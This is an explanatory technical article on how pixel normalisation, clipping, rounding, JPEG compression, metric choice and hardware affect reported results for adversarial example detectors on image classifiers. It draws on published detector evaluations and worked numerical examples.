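# Reporting pixel normalisation, hardware and baseline tuning in evaluations of adversarial example detectors

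## What does an adversarial example detector do, and how is it scored?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Typically, it is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that the classifier now assigns to another class. An adversarial example detector works alongside the classifier. It scores each input and flags it as adversarial when the score passes a threshold. The operator decides what happens next. For example, *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a semi-autonomous system could switch off its automatic mode and call for a person.

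Papers that propose a detector usually report how well it separates attacked images from ordinary ones. The figures depend on how the software scaled the pixel values, what machine ran the test, and how the researchers chose settings for their own detector and the ones they compared it with. Papers often omit these details. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers and a few public image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet holds larger photographs in many more classes.

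### The perturbation budget

An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with a different one, so researchers cap the change at a perturbation budget, written ε. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) write the attacker's aim as g(x′) ≠ g(x) subject to Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε, where g is the classifier, x is the original image, x′ is the altered copy and Δ measures the size of the change. Attackers commonly use one of three measures, called norms.

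Suppose an attacker changes an image of four grey pixels from 100, 150, 200 and 50 to 104, 146, 202 and 50, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The differences are 4, −4, 2 and 0. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, √(16 + 16 + 4) = 6. The L0 norm is the number of altered pixels, here 3. The alteration is therefore within a budget of 5 under L∞ but exceeds it under L2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the L∞ size becomes 4/255, or about 0.016, while the L0 size stays at 3. A budget given only as "ε = 4" is ambiguous without the norm and the pixel scale.

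The attack's budget, ε, can determine whether a detector works. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) tested eight detectors in the same environment. One of the attacks was the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. On CIFAR-10, the detector MagNet flagged 0.72% of the successful attacks at a budget of 8, 3.11% at 16 and 100% at 32. It also flagged 0.77% of ordinary images, so at a budget of 8 it did no better than chance.

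### One image through the pipeline

Suppose a tester starts with a 500 by 375 pixel JPEG photograph of a dog. Software decodes the file into whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), then resizes the picture to the 224 by 224 pixels that the classifier expects. The tester has now chosen a decoding library and a resizing method, including whether to crop the picture or squash it. CIFAR-10 images need no resizing if the classifier takes 32 by 32 images directly.

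Next the software divides by 255, so a red value of 128 becomes 0.502. It then applies pixel normalisation, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation for each colour channel. With the constants commonly used for ImageNet, 0.485 and 0.229 for red, the value becomes (0.502 − 0.485)/0.229, or about 0.07. To repeat the test, a reader needs to know the constants and whether the attack took place before or after normalisation, because the same ε corresponds to a different change in pixel value in each case.

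For the adversarial half of the test set, the attack commonly alters each image after scaling and before normalisation, and keeps every altered value between 0 and 1. The tester chooses the attack, its budget and its number of steps, then decides which altered images to count, because some attacks fail and the classifier still gives the right answer. Suppose 800 of 1,000 attacked images fool the classifier. If the detector flags 760 of those 800 and 100 of the 200 failures, its detection rate is 95% on successful attacks and 86% on all of them. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successes. In one paper, Metzen and colleagues kept every altered image when the attacker ignored the detector, but dropped the failures when the attacker also tried to fool the detector, since such an attacker could trivially get past the detector by leaving the image unchanged.

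The classifier now turns the image into a list of class probabilities, and the detector computes its score. Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, needs only those probabilities. It simplifies the image, for instance by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities before and after. Suppose the classifier assigns the ordinary photograph probabilities of 0.90 for dog, 0.08 for cat and 0.02 for fox before squeezing, and 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03 after. The score is 0.08. For the attacked copy, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 before squeezing and 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 after, so the score is 1.0. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector passes the original and flags the copy.

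Testers usually calibrate a threshold such as 0.6 by running the detector on a set of ordinary images and picking the value that flags a chosen share of them. Papers need to report that set too, because the detector seldom flags exactly the same share of new images. Aldahdooh and colleagues calibrated MagNet on 5,000 images held back from the training data, aiming to flag 1% of ordinary images on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. On the test images, the rates were 0.2% and 0.77%. If a paper gives only the target rate, that figure can be far from the share of ordinary test images its detector actually flagged.

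### Catches, false alarms and the choice of threshold

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

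Two common metrics each reduce the ROC curve to one number. AUROC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random ordinary one, with ties counting half. It requires no threshold, and 50% is chance. FPR at 95% TPR is the share of ordinary inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of adversarial inputs, so lower is better.

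These summaries can disagree with each other and with what an operator needs. Imagine two detectors, A and B, tested on the same 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images:

| Ordinary images wrongly flagged | Adversarial images flagged by A | Adversarial images flagged by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (FPR 1%) | 600 | 300 |
| 50 (FPR 5%) | 700 | 800 |
| 100 (FPR 10%) | 750 | 950 |
| 400 (FPR 40%) | 950 | 990 |

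At an FPR of 1%, A flags twice as many attacks as B. At 5%, B flags more, and if straight lines join the points, the two curves cross at 4%. The AUROC, computed from the same lines, is about 90.5% for A and 95.5% for B. B also has the lower FPR at 95% TPR, 10% against 40% for A. A paper promoting B could truthfully report either summary, even though an operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms would be better off with A.

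Such operators are probably common. If a service receives a million images and 1,000 of them are adversarial, A at an FPR of 1% flags 600 attacks and 9,990 ordinary images. B at 10% flags 950 attacks and 99,900 ordinary images, which someone has to handle. Low rates are also the hardest to measure. Ten false alarms in 1,000 ordinary images give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

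Published comparisons have the same problem. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested detectors on MNIST against attacks made with full knowledge of the classifier. NIC had an average detection rate of 99.84% at an FPR of 10.12%, while MagNet averaged 78.69% at an FPR of 0.2%. These figures don't show which detector would have the higher detection rate at the same FPR.

The meanings of TPR and FPR need checking because they depend on which class a paper treats as positive. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) treats ordinary images as positives, so its TPR is the share of ordinary images that the detector lets through. Its "true negative rate at 95% TPR" is therefore what most security papers would call TPR at 5% FPR. Swapping the classes doesn't change AUROC if the direction of the score is also reversed, but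 it moves FPR at 95% TPR to a different point on the curve. For detector B in the table, that figure is 10% with adversarial images as positives and 20% with ordinary images as positives. The 20% is the share of attacks that B misses when it passes 95% of ordinary images.

### Detectors trained on attacks, detectors fitted on ordinary images

Some detectors learn from examples of attacks. Metzen and colleagues, for example, attached a small network to the inner layers of a classifier and trained it on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images. Other detectors learn only from ordinary images and flag whatever departs from them. This difference affects how to interpret a score, because a detector has an advantage when it is tested on the same attack it was trained on.

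Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) belongs to the group that learns from attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measure how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance from an input, using the values inside each layer of the classifier. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest ordinary images in a batch, the estimate is

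LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

The LID estimate is about 1.4 for three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and about 19 for distances 3.6, 3.8 and 4. Nearly equal distances are typical of spaces with many dimensions, and Ma and colleagues argue that attacks push images into such regions. A logistic regression, trained on ordinary, noisy and attacked images, then combines the estimates from all layers. Anyone using the method must choose the number of neighbours, the batch size, the layers, the noise and the attack used for training. Ma and colleagues state most of these: batches of 100, pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, and 20 or 30 neighbours depending on the dataset. The attack's settings also matter. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective against adversarial examples made on a different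 network.

The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues sits less neatly in either group. It computes the average feature vector μ_c for each class and a shared covariance matrix Σ from ordinary training images, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to departures in directions where ordinary images vary little. Computing this score requires no attacked images, but Lee and colleagues also combine the scores of several layers, using weights learned from attacked images. A user also has to choose the layers and the size of a small adjustment that the method makes to the input before scoring. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), on defences for language models, still describes the score as standard for detecting adversarial examples.

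Feature squeezing and MagNet need only ordinary images for calibration or training. With feature squeezing, the user chooses the squeezers, their strength, the distance measure for comparing the two outputs, and the threshold. Aldahdooh and colleagues reduced colour to 1 bit per channel on MNIST and 5 bits on CIFAR-10, and used a 2 by 2 smoothing filter. MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) trains autoencoders, networks that learn to copy their input to their output, and flags an image if the copy is poor or if the classifier's prediction changes on the copy. The user chooses the autoencoder design, the error measure and the thresholds. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) soon reported a success rate above 99% against MagNet for an attacker who built a private copy of the defence and attacked that copy.

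### Ten detectors re-examined

Systematic doubt about detector scores began with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). The paper tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against one strong attack, an iterative search for the smallest L2 change that yields a chosen wrong class. Six did significantly worse than their inventors had believed, even though the attacker did not know a detector was present. Carlini and Wagner then built adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the detector, and evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

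Some failures had mundane causes. One detector looked for unusual weight on the late principal components of an image, the directions in which the training data hardly vary. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of ordinary digit images are nearly always zero and attacks disturb them. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary and adversarial images. The attacker's settings also affected how strong a detector looked. Against a detector based on random changes to the classifier, their first adaptive attack left 60% of adversarial examples detectable, but a second attack with a better objective fooled it 98% of the time.

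Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because no code was public, even after they had written to the researchers. When a rebuilt detector performs badly, it can be hard to tell whether the fault lies with the method or with the copy. For example, Carlini and Wagner found the detector of Metzen and colleagues difficult to train, and tried different optimisers, initial values and hyperparameters (settings that a researcher chooses and the training does not learn). Their best version flagged 81% of the strong attacks at an FPR of 28%. It also flagged about 99% of simpler attacks, which suggests that the stronger attack explains most of the drop, though better settings might have recovered part of it.

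Their advice on reporting still holds. A detector paper should give both TPR and FPR, at a minimum the TPR at an FPR of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve. Accuracy alone is not enough, because very different detectors can have the same accuracy. On a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, so a detector scores 60% if it flags 20% of attacks and no ordinary images, or if it flags every attack and 80% of ordinary images. Metzen and colleagues had reported this kind of balanced accuracy.

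### Re-running, repeating and comparing

"Reproducible" covers several aims that call for different information. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses definitions from the US National Academy of Sciences. Computational reproducibility means that an independent team obtains consistent results with the same data, code and computing environment. For a detector, this requires the artefact (the code, data and trained models released with the paper) and the versions of the underlying software. A successful re-run does not show that the result is correct because, as Olszewski and colleagues point out, an error in the code will produce the same wrong number again.

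Replicability means asking the same question again with different methods or newly collected data. A team that rebuilds a detector from its description is closer to this aim, and needs a complete description more than the original files. A single replication, whether it succeeds or fails, does not prove the first result true or false. Olszewski and colleagues distinguish replicability from generalizability, which is whether a finding holds in other settings, such as another classifier or image collection.

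Two papers can both be reproducible and still report scores that aren't comparable. For example, Ma and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.94% for their detector, LID, on CIFAR-10 against a Carlini–Wagner-type attack. Lee and colleagues, who use LID as a baseline (an earlier method for comparison), report 82.23% for what looks like the same test, and 95.84% for the Mahalanobis detector. Ma and colleagues used a 12-layer network and trained the detector on 80% of the test images that the network had classified correctly, while Lee and colleagues used a 34-layer network and trained on 10% of the test images. The attack settings may differ as well. All three scores may be correct, but subtracting a score in one paper from a score in the other doesn't measure progress, and LID's 98.94% doesn't show that it beats the later Mahalanobis detector.

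A paper can also report a figure under the wrong metric. In their introduction, Lee and colleagues give 82.9% and 95.8% for this comparison as true negative rates at 95% TPR, but their results section gives almost identical numbers as AUROCs. The results table supports AUROC. A third test of LID, by Aldahdooh and colleagues, used 30 neighbours on CIFAR-10 and 20 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Ma and colleagues had used 20 on CIFAR-10 and 30 on SVHN. Either choice may be reasonable because the underlying classifiers differed, but the two groups did not test the same detector.

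## How does pixel normalisation change the attack and the detector's score?

Normalisation does not change the picture, and a classifier trained on normalised images needs it. But if attack code applies a budget meant for ordinary pixel values to normalised ones, the detector is tested on a different amount of change from the one stated in the paper. The mistake is easy to miss because the attack still runs and many of the altered images may still fool the classifier.

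### Converting the budget

Let x be a pixel value between 0 and 1, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of its colour channel. The classifier receives z = (x − μ)/σ. If an attack adds δ to z, the corresponding pixel value becomes

x′ = σ(z + δ) + μ = x + σδ.

Normalising a pixel value x to z = (x − μ)/σ divides any perturbation by σ, while the mean μ cancels. A budget of ε on z is therefore a budget of εσ in pixel units, and a tester who wants a pixel budget of ε has to allow ε/σ on z.

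For CIFAR-10, σ is close to 0.25 in every channel, so a limit of 8/255 applied after normalisation amounts to about 2/255 on the original pixel scale. The attack can therefore move each value by at most about 2 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, when the tester intended to allow 8. Some CIFAR-10 code divides by about 0.20 instead, which gives a limit of 1.6 levels. The usual ImageNet deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue give limits of 1.83, 1.79 and 1.80 levels.

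The same formula applies to other input ranges. A classifier that takes values from −1 to 1 uses z = 2x − 1, which is normalisation with μ = σ = 0.5, so the budget halves. One that takes values from 0 to 255 has σ = 1/255, so the budget is divided by 255.

| Range or normalisation of the classifier's input | Real change if ε = 8/255 is applied there | Correct clipping limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8 levels | 0 and 1 |
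| −0.5 to 0.5 | 8 levels | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| −1 to 1 | 4 levels | −1 and 1 |
| CIFAR-10, red channel (μ = 0.491, σ = 0.247) | 2.0 levels | −1.99 and 2.06 |
| ImageNet, red channel (μ = 0.485, σ = 0.229) | 1.8 levels | −2.12 and 2.25 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.03 levels | 0 and 255 |

The opposite mistake is to convert twice, by dividing ε by σ when the model already contains the normalisation. On CIFAR-10, this turns a budget of 8 levels into about 32. In the tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, MagNet missed almost every attack at 8 levels but detected every attack at 32.

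An L2 budget shrinks in the same way if all channels share one σ. If they don't, the attack can change channels with a larger σ slightly more for the same share of the budget. L0 budgets are unaffected. An iterative attack's step size shrinks with ε. For one common iterative attack, the attack library Torchattacks has a default budget of 8/255 and a default step of 2/255. On normalised CIFAR-10 images, these become about 2/255 and 0.5/255 on the original pixel scale. The attack still needs four steps to use its full budget, so its progress looks normal.

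### Clipping limits

After each step, an attack has to clip pixel values to the range that real images can have. If that range is −0.5 to 0.5, σ is 1, so the clipping limits need converting but the perturbation budget does not.

Suppose the code keeps limits of 0 and 1 for such a classifier. A dark pixel at x = 0.2 has z = −0.3, and clipping raises it to 0, which is mid-grey, a change of about 76 levels. If clipping is the last operation, the whole darker half of the image turns mid-grey, and almost any detector should flag it. If the code enforces the budget last, it pulls the pixel back to z = −0.3 + ε. Nearly every dark pixel then brightens by the full ε, even where darkening it would have helped the attack, so the attacker loses control of much of the image. The upper limit of 1 also lets a white pixel at z = 0.5 rise to 0.531, which is brighter than any value an image file can hold.

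The effect is stronger with full normalisation. Limits of 0 and 1 on normalised ImageNet values confine red to levels 124 to 182, which leaves the picture with low contrast. A detector tested on such images could score very well just by recognising the low contrast. Errors with limits occur in practice. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, had different pixel limits in its description and its code.

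### Why a weaker attack can raise or lower the score

An attack at half or a quarter of the intended strength affects detectors differently. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested their own detector, which rounds pixels to prime numbers, and several older ones on CIFAR-10. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks; Auto-PGD, an iterative attack that adjusts its own step size; and the single-step fast gradient sign method. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary and attacked images combined, where chance is 50%.

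| Attack | Budget | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing | MagNet | Prime rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 4/255 | 68.9 | 82.7 | 74.1 | 97.9 |
| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 90.4 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 97.7 |
| Auto-PGD | 4/255 | 68.3 | 81.4 | 73.6 | 97.6 |
| Auto-PGD | 8/255 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 97.5 |
| Fast gradient sign | 4/255 | 73.8 | 60.9 | 44.7 | 98.0 |
| Fast gradient sign | 8/255 | 85.9 | 63.4 | 44.4 | 97.7 |

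Kaul and colleagues put an 8 after the attack's name to mark the higher budget, so the unmarked results presumably use the lower one, 4/255.

Applying 8/255 to inputs that run from −1 to 1 would be equivalent to an attack at 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. Under AutoAttack, this mistake would make the reported Mahalanobis score more than 21 points too low and the feature-squeezing score about 3 points too high. It would also change the ranking, because feature squeezing leads the Mahalanobis detector by 14 points at 4/255 but trails it by 11 at 8/255.

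The shift comes entirely from the attacked images. Under AutoAttack, the larger budget raises the Mahalanobis detector's TPR from 50.6% to 93.6% and lowers feature squeezing's from 86.5% to 79.9%. Assuming equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images, these TPRs and the accuracies imply an FPR of about 13% for the Mahalanobis detector and 21% for feature squeezing at both budgets.

How each method works suggests why. A larger change can push an image's features further from those of ordinary images, which raises the Mahalanobis distance. With feature squeezing, a small adversarial change is easy to smooth away, so the prediction flips back and the score is high. A larger change can survive the smoothing, so the classifier gives the same wrong answer before and after it and the score stays low. The single-step attack doesn't fit this pattern, because feature squeezing does slightly better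 against it at the larger budget.

Kaul and colleagues also report two different results for projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats small gradient steps, and label both "PGD" without the perturbation budget. The Mahalanobis detector scores 91.3% in one table and 71.3% in another. A remark in their text indicates that the second result used a budget of 4/255, which leaves 8/255 for the first. If so, feature squeezing again moves in the opposite direction and falls from 81.1% at 4/255 to 74.4% at 8/255. A reader who doesn't know the budgets could mistake the 20-point gap for a contradiction.

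For detectors trained on attacks, the score also depends on the perturbation budget used in training. Metzen and colleagues found that larger budgets generally made attacks easier to detect. Detectors trained on small changes worked reasonably well on large ones, but those trained on large changes did poorly on small ones. A scale error in only the training set or only the test set could therefore lower the score more if it makes the training changes too large relative to the test changes than if it makes them too small.

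Their experiment with ten ImageNet classes produced an exception. The detector did no better than chance when trained and tested on an iterative L2 attack with a budget of 400 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is roughly one level per pixel value for a 224 by 224 colour image. Yet a detector trained at a budget of 1,200 recognised the weaker attack with 78% accuracy. The weaker attack was therefore detectable, but too faint for a detector to learn from directly. Someone who shrank the budget by accident could easily and wrongly conclude that the detector design had failed.

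A smaller budget also changes which images end up in the test. Fewer attacks succeed, and those that do tend to involve images the classifier was already unsure about. If the tester counts only successful attacks, the detector is scored on this unusual group, whereas counting every altered image produces a test set that includes many nearly unchanged images with little for the detector to pick up.

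### How attack libraries handle the scale

The usual remedy is to put normalisation inside the model, so that the attack works directly on x, whose values lie between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x is the gradient with respect to z, divided by σ. Since σ is positive, the gradient keeps its sign, and a sign-based attack moves each pixel in the same direction as before, but by the correct amount on the 0-to-1 scale.

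With Foolbox, another library of attacks, the user declares the pixel bounds and the preprocessing when wrapping a classifier. Foolbox's example script *single attack pytorch resnet18* sets the bounds to 0 and 1 and passes the ImageNet means and standard deviations separately. Older Foolbox documentation lists 0 to 1 and 0 to 255 as the usual bounds, so the declaration matters. The library can also convert a model to different bounds and update the preprocessing to match. SecML's tutorial *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet* likewise applies the limits of 0 and 1 to the image before normalisation.

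Torchattacks expects images with values between 0 and 1. A user whose images are already normalised can give the library the means and standard deviations, and it undoes the normalisation before attacking. One user, talrub (2024), asked in *set_normalization_used* why this was necessary when the model had been trained on normalised images. The classifier needs normalised values, but the attack's budget and limits refer to pixel values, so a user who skips the setting with normalised images gets both wrong.

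None of these arrangements can check what the user declares. General tests of an attack may reveal a mistake, depending on its size. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends confirming that attacks succeed more often as the budget grows, and that the classifier does no better than random guessing when the budget is very large. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, which leaves the classifier nothing to distinguish one image from another.

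These tests would catch an ε on the 0 to 1 scale applied to values from 0 to 255, because a nominal budget of 0.5 would then be half a pixel level and accuracy would hardly drop. They could easily miss the CIFAR-10 error, because a nominal 0.5 is then about 0.125, or 32 levels, which is still enough for a strong attack to defeat an ordinary classifier. The curve of success against budget keeps its shape and is only stretched along the budget axis. A more direct check is to convert the attacked images back to pixels, subtract the originals and look at the largest difference.

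Papers also sometimes misprint attack settings or mix their scales. Kaul and colleagues give AutoAttack's budgets as 4/225 and 8/225 in a table but as 4/255 and 8/255 in the text. The first pair is probably a typing error, since it would equal 4.5 and 9.1 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. In a passage on how many steps an attack needs, Carlini and colleagues combine a budget of 8/255 with a step size of 1. The step must be on the 0 to 255 scale, because a step of 1 on the 0 to 1 scale would turn black into white.

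### Rounding to whole levels

In an ordinary image, every value of x is a multiple of 1/255. Attack code works with decimal numbers and can leave a pixel at 128.37/255. If the tester passes that result to the detector without rounding it, attacked and ordinary images differ in a way unrelated to fooling a classifier.

A detector could multiply each pixel value by 255 and report the share of values more than 0.01 away from a whole number. The share is zero for an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 98% for an attacked image if the attack leaves fractional parts spread evenly. This detector has an AUROC of 100%, but it uses no information about the classifier and would flag harmless random noise just as readily. If the tester rounds the attacked images to whole levels, as happens when they are saved as ordinary 8-bit files, both groups score zero and the AUROC drops to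 50%.

No real detector is this crude, but a network trained to separate the two groups can use any regular difference between them. It is hard to find a clear published case of an image detector whose score came from unrounded pixels, and they can't explain some early results. Metzen and colleagues used whole-number budgets and, in their standard L∞ attacks, moved pixels in whole levels. Those attacked images stayed on the same grid as the originals, and the detector still recognised them well. Their L2 attacks didn't keep pixels on the grid, because a step along the gradient moves different pixels by different fractions.

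An attack that searches for the smallest possible change may spread tiny fractions of a level over many pixels, and rounding can remove enough of them to restore the right answer. A tester therefore has to run the classifier again after rounding. Rounding can also push a change over the limit. A budget of 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale is 7.65 levels, and a pixel that has moved by the full amount rounds to 8. If the scale error applies the same budget to inputs from 0 to 255, the change is at most 0.03 levels and rounding removes it. The "attacked" set then consists of the original images, so the detector's apparent TPR equals its FPR.

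### A detector that rounds to primes

The pixel scale is part of the method in Kaul and colleagues' detector, which is designed for values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by 10ᵏ, drops the decimals and replaces the result with the neighbouring prime below or above, depending on a secret bit for each pixel. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38 and then 37 or 41, which the method converts back to 0.37 or 0.41. The detector compares an image's neighbours in this rounded space with its neighbours among the classifier's internal features, on the idea that an attack disturbs the two differently.

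This procedure would not work on normalised pixels, because many are negative and have no prime to round to. The rounding must happen before normalisation, even though the classifier computes its features from normalised pixels.

Kaul and colleagues define the absorption radius as the largest change to a pixel that leaves its rounded value the same. For k = 4 they give a radius of at most 1.8 × 10⁻³, while a single level (1/255) is about 3.9 × 10⁻³. The widest gap between neighbouring primes below 10,000 is 36, from 9,551 to 9,587, so a value in the middle is 18 steps of 10⁻⁴ from either end. One level is about 39 steps, so if the images hold whole levels, any change to a pixel moves it past at least one prime and the method absorbs nothing. At k = 4 it can absorb only changes too small to save in an ordinary image file.

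Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that typical attack budgets exceed the radius, and argue that attacks are then detectable because they cross from one prime to another. Their own test of k raises a question about how much the radius matters. Accuracy stayed between about 95.4% and 95.7% for every k from 3 to 8, while the radius given by the widest gap fell from 0.01 (about two and a half pixel levels) at k = 3 to about 0.000001 at k = 8. If absorption contributed much to detection, a change this large should have affected the score.

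Since the method is sensitive to fractions of a level, it also needs a test on rounded attacks. At k = 4, the 256 levels produce only 256 of the 10,000 or so possible whole numbers, and unrounded attacks can produce the others. Kaul and colleagues tested the detector on images with added Gaussian noise and report 96.4% accuracy. However, those images came from a public collection that stores them in whole levels, so this result can't rule out a rounding effect. When they replaced the primes with evenly spaced values, average accuracy fell from 94% to 62%, which counts against a simple version of the rounding explanation.

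### Resizing and JPEG compression

Rounding and resizing are both examples of a wider problem, in which ordinary and attacked images have been processed differently. If software halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels, an attack that alternates between +8 and −8 levels in a chessboard pattern disappears, while one that adds 8 levels everywhere survives in full. Attacks with the same budget at the original size can therefore differ greatly after resizing. Averaging can also turn ordinary pixels at levels 100, 101, 101 and 103 into 101.25, so ordinary images may contain fractional levels while attacked images saved after resizing contain only whole levels.

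JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and discards fine detail, which leaves faint patterns. Public photographs often come as JPEG files, while researchers tend to save attacked images in a lossless format. A detector that separates the two groups may be responding to the file format.

Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, ran into this problem repeatedly. They took part in ImageCLEF 2026, a competition that included making and recognising fake photographs of faces. They generated 1,002 fake faces and altered them with PGD at a budget of 2/255, so that twelve real-or-fake face classifiers would label them real. The attack simulated JPEG compression at every step to help the changes survive it. Kim and colleagues then looked for ways to detect the altered images.

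Kim and colleagues' first detector cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the outputs of eight classifiers changed. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.981 on these 24 numbers. But when they compressed 20 real photographs, the classifiers responded almost the same way as they did to attacked images. Adding noise, blur or rotation produced responses that were less similar. They had to estimate how compressed the competition's test images were, and the detector's false alarm rate on these images ranged from 6.7% at the highest estimated quality to 87.2% at the lowest.

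A Mahalanobis distance from a single layer of features did even worse. Its AUROC for separating attacked images from compressed real images was between 0.01 and 0.18, which means the detector nearly always gave the compressed image a higher anomaly score than the attacked one.

### From a perfect pilot to no detections

Kim and colleagues next fitted class averages and covariances at each of five layers of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and trained a logistic regression to combine the five resulting Mahalanobis distances. The pilot used 100 images from each of four groups: real faces, generated faces before the attack, real faces compressed as JPEGs, and attacked faces. The combined detector had an AUROC of 1.000 against each of the three unattacked groups, although two of the layers had failed on compressed images by themselves, with AUROCs of 0.463 and 0.193.

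The pilot's most informative comparison is between generated faces before and after the attack, because those pictures differ only in the adversarial change. The real faces came from video frames and the attacked ones from an image generator, so a detector can separate real from attacked faces without detecting the attack.

For the full test set of 24,404 images, Kim and colleagues refitted the averages and covariances on the pilot and test images together, but kept the decision rule from the pilot. The detector flagged 0.0% of the images. That figure alone would be hard to interpret, because nobody had labelled which test images other teams had attacked. But the detector also missed all 1,002 of the team's own attacked images, even though cross-validation still gave an AUROC of 1.000.

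Kim and colleagues attribute this failure to a change in the scale of the distances, not to JPEG compression. The average distance rose from 224 in the pilot to 1,514 on the full test set, so a boundary learned on the smaller distances no longer applied. They say the distances rose because the full test set was more varied, which gave a broader covariance.

The change of scale is well documented, but this explanation of it seems incomplete. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the covariance, so a broader covariance should by itself make distances smaller. The number of images may have mattered more. With a few hundred images and about a thousand features per layer, the fitting method has to smooth the covariance heavily, which can hide directions where images hardly vary. With thousands of images, the fitted covariance captures those directions, and small departures along them add a lot to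 the distance.

Scale does not seem to be the whole problem either. Kim and colleagues tried five repairs, including rescaling each dimension and choosing a threshold on the raw distances, but none detected more than 4.4% of their own attacked images. If only the units had changed and the attacked images had kept their positions relative to the other images, at least one repair should have done much better.

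Kim and colleagues had more success with a method close to feature squeezing, which smooths the image with a 3 by 3 median filter and measures how much the classifier's output moves. The scale of the numbers mattered here too. One classifier's raw output shifted by an average of 31 on attacked images and 0.85 on real ones. After conversion to a probability and back, the shift of 31 shrank to 0.30, because the computer's precision is too limited for probabilities so close to 0 or 1. They at first overlooked the signal for this reason.

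The best of six classifiers had an AUROC of 0.98 on the team's own attacked images and between 0.81 and 0.89 on other kinds of attacked fakes. JPEG compression still weakened detection: on attacked face swaps, where one person's face replaces another's, the AUROC fell from 0.85 at quality 95 to 0.69 at quality 80 and 0.47 at quality 70, which is no better than chance.

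## Can hardware or software change a detection result?

The same detector can give slightly different scores for the same image on two machines, because machines can round their calculations at different points. The effect is probably small for most image detectors. Hardware also limits how strong an attack researchers can run, and speed claims mean little without it, so papers should name the hardware they used.

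### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16, a format with 16 bits per number. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in that order gives 1, because the first two numbers cancel. Adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503, but FP16 cannot represent that number and rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

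The size of the error depends on the precision. FP32, the usual format for image classifiers, stores 23 binary digits after the leading one. FP16 stores 10, and BF16, which is common in large language models, stores 7. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate the effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 comes first, each small number is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1 each time. In FP32 both orders give the same answer.

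Neural networks largely compute sums with hundreds or thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum into parts, computes them at the same time and then combines the results. The split depends on the GPU model and the software library. The library contains many routines for multiplying matrices and selects one based on the GPU and the matrix sizes. A larger batch (the group of images the GPU processes together) makes the matrices larger, so it can also change the routine. Spreading a model over several GPUs adds another stage of combining partial sums.

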